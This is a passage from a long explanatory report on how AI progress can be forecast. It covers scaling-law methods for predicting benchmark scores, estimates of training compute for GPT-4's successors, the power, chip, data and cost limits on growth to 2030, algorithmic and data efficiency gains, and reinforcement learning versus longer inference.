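The two-step method needs a series of models trained in the same way, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public models that other people had already trained. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on eight common benchmarks. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family of models, this number rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more ability than others from the same compute.

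They then fitted S-shaped curves relating these three numbers to scores on harder tasks, using only the weaker models. Four of the tasks were on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. With many more models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. They could often predict where the rise would occur using models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

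The same method used weaker models' results to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. But it also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which did not exist until OpenAI had trained the model. To use the method before training, a developer would have to forecast those scores too, which adds another source of error.

### Fitting accuracy directly

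Another option is to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted this curve:

−ln(accuracy) = A / compute^α

Accuracy here is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, and A and α differ between tests. If α were 0.2, for example, a model that scored 20% would reach 36% with ten times the compute and 53% with a hundred times. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 used a similar curve.

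The Apple team fitted the direct curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then forecast scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct curve was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers argue that the two-step method does worse because its second step magnifies any error in the first.

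The team fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. It tested models only after pretraining, and even the largest was trained with roughly an eighth of GPT-3's compute. The curve also depends on the training data. Models trained on web text alone stayed at chance on maths and code.

### When small models score zero

A direct fit is of little use when every affordable model scores zero on the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Without hints, the Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

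Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both, then set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model would score unaided. They used only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and their forecast was within three points of the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which used 1,000 times as much compute. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and two much harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

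The three-point result came from a stronger form of help, in which a more capable model that had seen the solution influenced the small model's choice of each token. All the methods need either worked solutions or a stronger model. The researchers also left out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints, so they have not shown that the method can predict when a model will first solve a problem that no existing model can.

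### Forecasts within a run and across time

Hu, Lourie and Cho, with two colleagues, followed their work on irregular tasks with a method that does not assume any particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), they trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to learn how scores typically develop. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of training to forecast the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The network also did better than those curves on tasks it had not seen in training.

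This suggests that some irregular tasks are predictable, though not with a simple formula. About 90% of the improvement came from using the history of a run's scores. The network also gave a range for each forecast, which was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. But it can only forecast a run that has already started, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue that run but not predict what the next generation of models will be able to do. The researchers also tested it only on classification tasks, where the model picks from a set of options.

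Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked instead at whether a relationship between compute and scores lasts as training methods change. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that 98% of models, including post-trained ones, would not exceed. This gives developers a rough idea of the best score to expect from a given amount of compute. They fitted these estimates to models from one period, then counted how many models from the next period scored below them.

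On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These four covered knowledge, science questions and several kinds of reasoning. The average error over all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. These figures count only how many models crossed the boundary, not by how much, so they don't measure errors in the predicted scores. The periods after the first were only three months long, and the researchers tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered.

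Maths was the clearest exception, with newer models repeatedly crossing the old boundary. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest questions of a maths benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. A forecast based on pretraining compute could not have predicted this, because model size was fixed and the gain came largely from better training methods. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was one of the four stable benchmarks, whose boundaries barely moved in three months, but over a few years its limit for that model size still rose from 15% to 52%.

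### What can be forecast a generation ahead

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Most of these tests cover a much smaller increase: 6.7-fold for Apple's direct fit, fivefold for a forecast from the first 20% of a run, and none for Zhang and colleagues' boundary. The main exceptions are the GSM8K forecast with hints and OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which both covered an increase of about 1,000-fold. Both used a measure on which small models already scored above zero.

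Forecasts one generation ahead are therefore most likely to work for averages over many tests, such as the composite indices researchers use to track progress, and for knowledge tests on which smaller models already score above chance. Both are easiest to forecast when the developer keeps the same training recipe. Maths and coding scores are predictable under the same conditions, but a new post-training method can raise them far above the forecast.

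Forecasters cannot yet predict when models will first succeed at a task that all of them now fail, unless partial success can be measured. They also cannot use smaller models alone to predict performance on tasks whose trend reverses, such as Hindsight Neglect. There are probably also abilities that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not train a model for most of the tasks that users give it in a prompt, and probably do not know everything it can do.

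## How much computing power did GPT-4's successors use, and how far can it grow?

GPT-4's largest successors used much more computing power than GPT-4, but there is no sign that any single step matched the hundredfold increases of earlier generations. For about two years after March 2023, most of the best models used between one and three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra probably used more. OpenAI has published no FLOP figure for any of these models, so the comparisons depend on outside estimates and a few remarks by company staff.

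### Smaller models after GPT-4

After GPT-4, developers made their leading models smaller. Outsiders could tell from speed and price, because chips have to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each token, which makes smaller models faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used figures like these to estimate that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or around 200 billion, give or take a factor of two. Erdil's figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, comes from reports that OpenAI has not confirmed.

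One reason for the change was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than developers had planned for, so the cost of running a model became a large part of its total cost. Chinchilla's rule had already moved budgets from parameters to text, and the cost of serving so many users favoured even smaller models trained on more text than the rule recommends. Developers also learned to distil large models into small ones, for example by having the large model write training text for the small one. Reasoning models made fast, cheap tokens even more valuable, because they may generate ten tokens of working for each one the user sees.

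Training compute hardly grew in this period either, although a smaller model can take as much compute as a larger one if it is trained on more text. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model except Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 or less. Anthropic's chief executive had said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which implies about twice GPT-4's compute at the chip prices of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a similar amount and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

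xAI trained Grok 3 with around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 10 to 15 times as much as Grok 2. Grok 3 was far better than Grok 2, but only somewhat better than rivals' models trained with about a tenth of its compute. Epoch concluded that xAI's methods were less efficient than its competitors', and that the comparison with Grok 2 better showed the effect of scale alone.

Epoch noted that a similar pause followed GPT-3, and did not take this one as evidence that larger models had stopped being worthwhile. Training methods improve so quickly that a developer who waits gets a better model for the same compute. Larger runs also need new engineering and new hardware. A run occupies its chips for a few months, but the chips last several years, so buying a cluster costs about ten times as much as the run, or $3 billion of hardware for a $300 million run.

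### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's next large step in pretraining was GPT-4.5, developed under the name Orion. In December 2024, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that OpenAI had not yet released Orion and that Anthropic had held back a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for its strongest reasoning model, so customers would evidently pay for a better one. The newsletter inferred that the larger models were not much better.

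OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. If OpenAI achieved the tenfold increase in computing power it had aimed for, training the model took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an updated version of 3.5) and saw this as "a big disaster".

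Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show that the extra pretraining made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4.5 scored about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for the reasoning model o3, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. A lower loss is better, yet o3 ranked well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve a model than making it bigger, and GPT-4.5 came out just as this was becoming clear.

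Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the cheaper way to improve performance. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same spending on post-training would give similar overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving in pretraining is rough and varies between tests, but it explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

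Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time and chips. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023.

A training run that followed the old pattern would also have used much of OpenAI's computing power. By You's estimate, the company had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

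The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear what counts as a model's training compute. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the small one's total.

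### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Increasing post-training had been cheap because it started from a low base, but by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would become $200 million in eight months. Further increases would then no longer be a bargain compared with pretraining, so developers would have reason to increase both.

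OpenAI's disclosures about Astra fit this forecast. Aidan Clark, one of its research vice-presidents, said that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, the first time it had used so many. The account in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, calls Astra OpenAI's largest training project so far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave the figure of 100,000 and called using so many chips a feat of engineering, according to 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, an article on another Chinese site.

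The number of chips allows a rough estimate of the number of operations. The Texas site uses recent Nvidia chips that peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running 100,000 of them for three months at 40% of that speed would give about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs of two to four months at 30 to 50% of peak give 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷, or about 20 to 60 times GPT-4. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips and may have calculated at a lower precision, which is faster. Under the old pattern, GPT-6 would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP.

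OpenAI's loss figures are a second line of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-4.5 scored better. This supports Epoch's view that GPT-5 was a step back in pretraining. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

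The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. That change happened in 2024, so it cannot explain a sudden drop in 2026.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes from the data that pretraining is still improving. That is a fair reading, but pretraining can improve without getting larger. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and OpenAI has since got below 0.80. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, about ten times the compute and two years of better methods lowered the loss by 0.034. At that rate per tenfold increase in compute, reaching 0.80 would take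 a run about 170 times as large as GPT-4.5's, or roughly 40 times the central estimate for Astra, so most of the drop must have come from better methods. Pachocki's comment that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027 suggests the same explanation.

### Claude in 2026

Anthropic kept up with OpenAI in 2026, apparently with much smaller training runs. In December, it disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder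 Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the most likely are Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, replied to the post that both could have used more without contradicting the statement. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic has confirmed nothing about either model. Nesov had guessed the same figure for the smaller Claude Opus 4 models, then cut it to a quarter or less after Anthropic's disclosure. Outside estimates for other closed models could be wrong by as much.

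| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | estimate from the stated cost |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | builders' aim of a tenfold jump |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | outside estimate |
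| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10²⁶ | company statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | outside guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | calculation from the stated number of chips |

OpenAI has returned to larger pretraining, as Epoch expected, though Astra was probably only two to six times the size of GPT-4.5. The evidence that Anthropic has done the same is weaker. Its largest models may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its releases did not, and it has voluntarily postponed its next big pretraining run until January 2027 to slow development. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

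### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow. Electric power was the tightest limit, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹, training data about 2 × 10³⁰, and the time that each training step takes about 3 × 10³¹.

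At the study's growth rate of fourfold a year, training compute would rise from GPT-4's level to 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The central estimate for Astra is about a third of that, so the largest known runs are somewhat behind the trend. They would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year from now on to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

### Power, chips and memory

GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 chips, which would have drawn around 25 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. OpenAI's Texas site, planned for about 400,000 newer chips, needs roughly a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch's study projected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so companies are already building at the lower end of that range. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for its first Gemini model. Each site then needs less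 power, but the sites have to exchange data constantly and the run becomes less efficient.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training run is forecast to grow. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's note for Epoch, reports that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continues to the end of 2030, capacity will grow about 60-fold, while a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 250 times as much computing as Astra's. The largest run would then need about four times its current share of the world's capacity.

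New designs also take years to arrive in large numbers. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects only part of the installation to be complete in 2028, and most of it not until 2029.

Memory limits how large a model a developer can afford to run. A model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory of closely linked chips. A model with 7 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 terabytes. That would require five of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which hold about 1.5 terabytes each, but only half of one of its newer 72-chip racks. A developer without enough of these racks may be able to train a model that it cannot serve to users at a reasonable price.

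### Text and time

Under Chinchilla's rule, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion, or about 2,700 times as many as GPT-3 used. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a leading model in 2028 will have a quarter of the text it could use, and that a model in 2031 will have a fifteenth. Developers can repeat text, add images and video, or have models write new material, but all of these may be less useful per token than new human writing.

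Running the same chips for longer seems an easy way out. It helps less than one might expect, because training methods improve in the meantime. Suppose that they become twice as efficient every five months, the fast end of Epoch's estimates, and that a run has to keep the methods it started with. If a run of T months has to finish by a fixed date, its result is then worth

T × 2^(−T/5)

in units of a month's computing with the latest methods. This is greatest at about seven months. A seven-month run is worth only a third more than a three-month one, and a twelve-month run is worth less than a seven-month one. Slower progress in methods would make longer runs worthwhile, and so would a way to bring improvements into a run that has already begun.

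More chips do not shorten a run indefinitely either. Each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must happen in order. Extra chips let the model process more text per update, but beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves the update.

### Money

Training compute has grown mainly because companies spent more on it, and spending cannot multiply for long. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4, released in 2025, at around $500 million. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, spending must triple annually for compute to grow fourfold each year. A training run would then cost about $45 billion in 2029 and $430 billion in 2031. If the hardware costs ten times as much as the run, the clusters would cost $450 billion and $4.3 trillion. For comparison, Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and Alphabet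 planned capital spending of $85 billion. According to Transformer, OpenAI's multi-year deals for computing power could total more than $1 trillion.

Eventually, training compute can grow only as fast as chips improve and revenue rises. Nesov expects this to start around 2028 and forecasts that pretraining compute will grow 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, and after adjusting for the shortage of text, the step from the 2028 model to the 2031 model would be about two thirds as large as the step from 2026 to 2028, even though it takes a year longer.

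Companies already own or rent far more computing power than their largest training runs use. By Epoch AI's round figures, pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, or 4% of the roughly $5 billion a year that OpenAI was then spending on research compute. Capacity has grown since then. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*, although most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 400,000 chips planned for OpenAI's Texas site could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, roughly four times the central estimate of Astra's training compute. Epoch argued in 2025 that the gap between companies' total computing power and what their largest training runs use would let those runs grow quickly again once developers saw a reason to enlarge them.

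The gap can delay a slowdown by only a few years. If a company could make its largest run ten times bigger without buying more chips, that would cover about 20 months of fourfold annual growth. A developer that wants a much larger run also has to take chips from serving paying customers or from the experiments that lead to better training methods. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to users' requests, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

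## What besides larger training runs makes new models better?

Models have improved since GPT-4 partly because of larger training runs, and partly because of better training methods and data, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and letting models work longer on each answer.

### Measuring better methods

Researchers call improvements in training methods algorithmic progress. They usually measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, methods have become three times as efficient. Most estimates also include the effect of better training data.

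Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made an early and much-cited estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, then fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each parameter and training token counts for more in later models. The fit determines how much more. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. The uncertainty was wide, with a plausible halving time of about 5 to 14 months.

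That rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over the nine years from 2014. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so larger runs still contributed more. Ho and colleagues also warned that their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Later estimates, based mainly on benchmark scores, are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, and its main estimate is a sixfold gain a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a line for each level of ability through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example, in which GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 a month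 after its release with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 244 million-fold in a year.

Statistical fits use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The model in the 2024 study led by Anson Ho treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. If those with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. Ho now puts the gain at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

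### Effective compute

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and another later uses 10²⁶ FLOP and methods that are ten times as efficient. The second model has 10 × 10 = 100 times the effective compute of the first, and should perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using the old methods. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a further 100,000-fold increase after GPT-4 was for effective compute.

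Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough estimate of how much capability improves with effective compute. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored around one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people, enough to move an average candidate ahead of about 84% of the others.

A tenfold gain in efficiency is by definition equivalent to ten times the compute on the test used to measure the gain, and at the scale where researchers measured it. The two may not be equivalent on other tests or at other scales. For example, distilling a large model into a small one looks like a big gain in efficiency, but if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a developer cannot get a better one by using another 10²⁵ FLOP to distill it.

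Other improvements make something possible without saving any compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. The original transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, could in principle read a text of any length, but its memory demands left the chips almost idle on all but fairly short texts. A change to the attention operation in 2019 made long texts practical but performed somewhat worse on short ones, so it would look like a step backwards on a measure based on short passages.

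### Methods that pay off at scale

The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most saved less than half the compute. Together they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap.

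Unlike the other improvements, the switch from LSTMs to transformers helps more as compute increases, because a transformer's loss falls faster. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's accounted for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the target.

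If the result holds, some of what looks like steady invention comes from larger training runs. Developers adopted the transformer once, after 2017, but it saved them more compute each year because their models kept getting larger. Measured progress in methods would then slow if compute stopped growing. Small experiments could also miss a valuable idea, since its benefit might appear only in a large run.

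The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A series of ever-larger models of this kind becomes about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the measured rate against transformers is zero.

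### Better data

Larger training runs probably don't explain all of the improvement in new models. If methods had become ten times as efficient each year, they would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Yet the two networks are fairly similar. Capability also rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers now filter web text heavily, have models write additional text, and pay billions of dollars for specially made training material.

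In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better model-building recipes with those from better training text. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would predict.

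Choosing training text carefully probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless information. Besides saving compute, many better recipes keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't show up in an experiment with small models. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds a similar rate in a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a set loss as fast as possible. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year even though the contest fixes the training text. Gundlach doubts that better text alone explains the rest of the improvement, because GPT-2's developers repeated the same text many times and might have trained it with much less compute on a larger collection of similar quality.

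| Source | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Matching an existing level of ability | 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extended to large runs | 2.1-fold |
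| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and text | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Small models, text held fixed | 1.6-fold |

The low figures come from experiments with small models or from adding up the gains from known inventions. They leave out most of post-training, where much recent progress has occurred. The high figures cover more sources of progress but rely on compute estimates that developers have not confirmed.

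### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and it learns to do this well through reinforcement learning.

The developer starts with a pretrained model and usually trains it first on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then gets problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. It makes many attempts at each problem, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In the simplest version, the program grades only the final result, so the model learns whatever habits tend to produce right answers, such as checking a step or starting again.

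Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match the reasoning model o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The estimate is based on a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for earlier GPT models. Estimates for other tests and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied widely but centred on about ten times, while the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

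Reasoning models did much better on maths but hardly any better on a test of creative writing or on guessing where a photo was taken. They showed no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks. A program can check a sum much more easily than a story, and developers had also put more effort into maths.

*RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-4o and o3 are nearly identical, which fits this account.

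### Thinking for longer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more work on a problem by writing more tokens. It can also make several attempts and pick the best. Both methods use extra computing power for answering instead of training.

Inference compute can substitute for training compute at a roughly predictable rate. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, 10 times as much training compute has about the same effect as 32 times as much inference compute.

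Suppose a model cost $100 million to train. Training it with ten times the compute would add a one-time cost of $900 million, while having it think 32 times as long would multiply the cost of every answer by 32. The two options cost the same if serving the original model would have cost about $30 million over its lifetime. A popular chatbot costs far more than that to serve, so more training is cheaper. Longer thinking may be cheaper for a model that works on only a few very hard research problems.

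MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that longer thinking also has a limit, with each further increase in tokens helping less until performance levels off.

### Ord's argument

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales badly, and that most of the gain from reasoning models has come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show scores on the AIME, an American maths competition for school students, against the compute used for thinking and for reinforcement learning. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord infers that each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

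The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. Because the axis is logarithmic, the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 agrees fairly well, since a 10,000-fold increase raises the score from about 26% to 88%. Combining this with the trade-off between thinking and training, Ord estimates that an improvement the size of a full GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

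Reinforcement learning gives a model much less to learn from than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the only feedback on an attempt thousands of tokens long may be whether it was right or wrong. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

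Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise total training compute by only about 9%. If it already used as much as pretraining, the same increase would multiply the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected other developers to follow soon, and concluded that longer thinking was the only form of scaling left.

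Longer thinking is expensive for a company with many users. In one comparison, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for each long answer separately.

### How well the argument has held up

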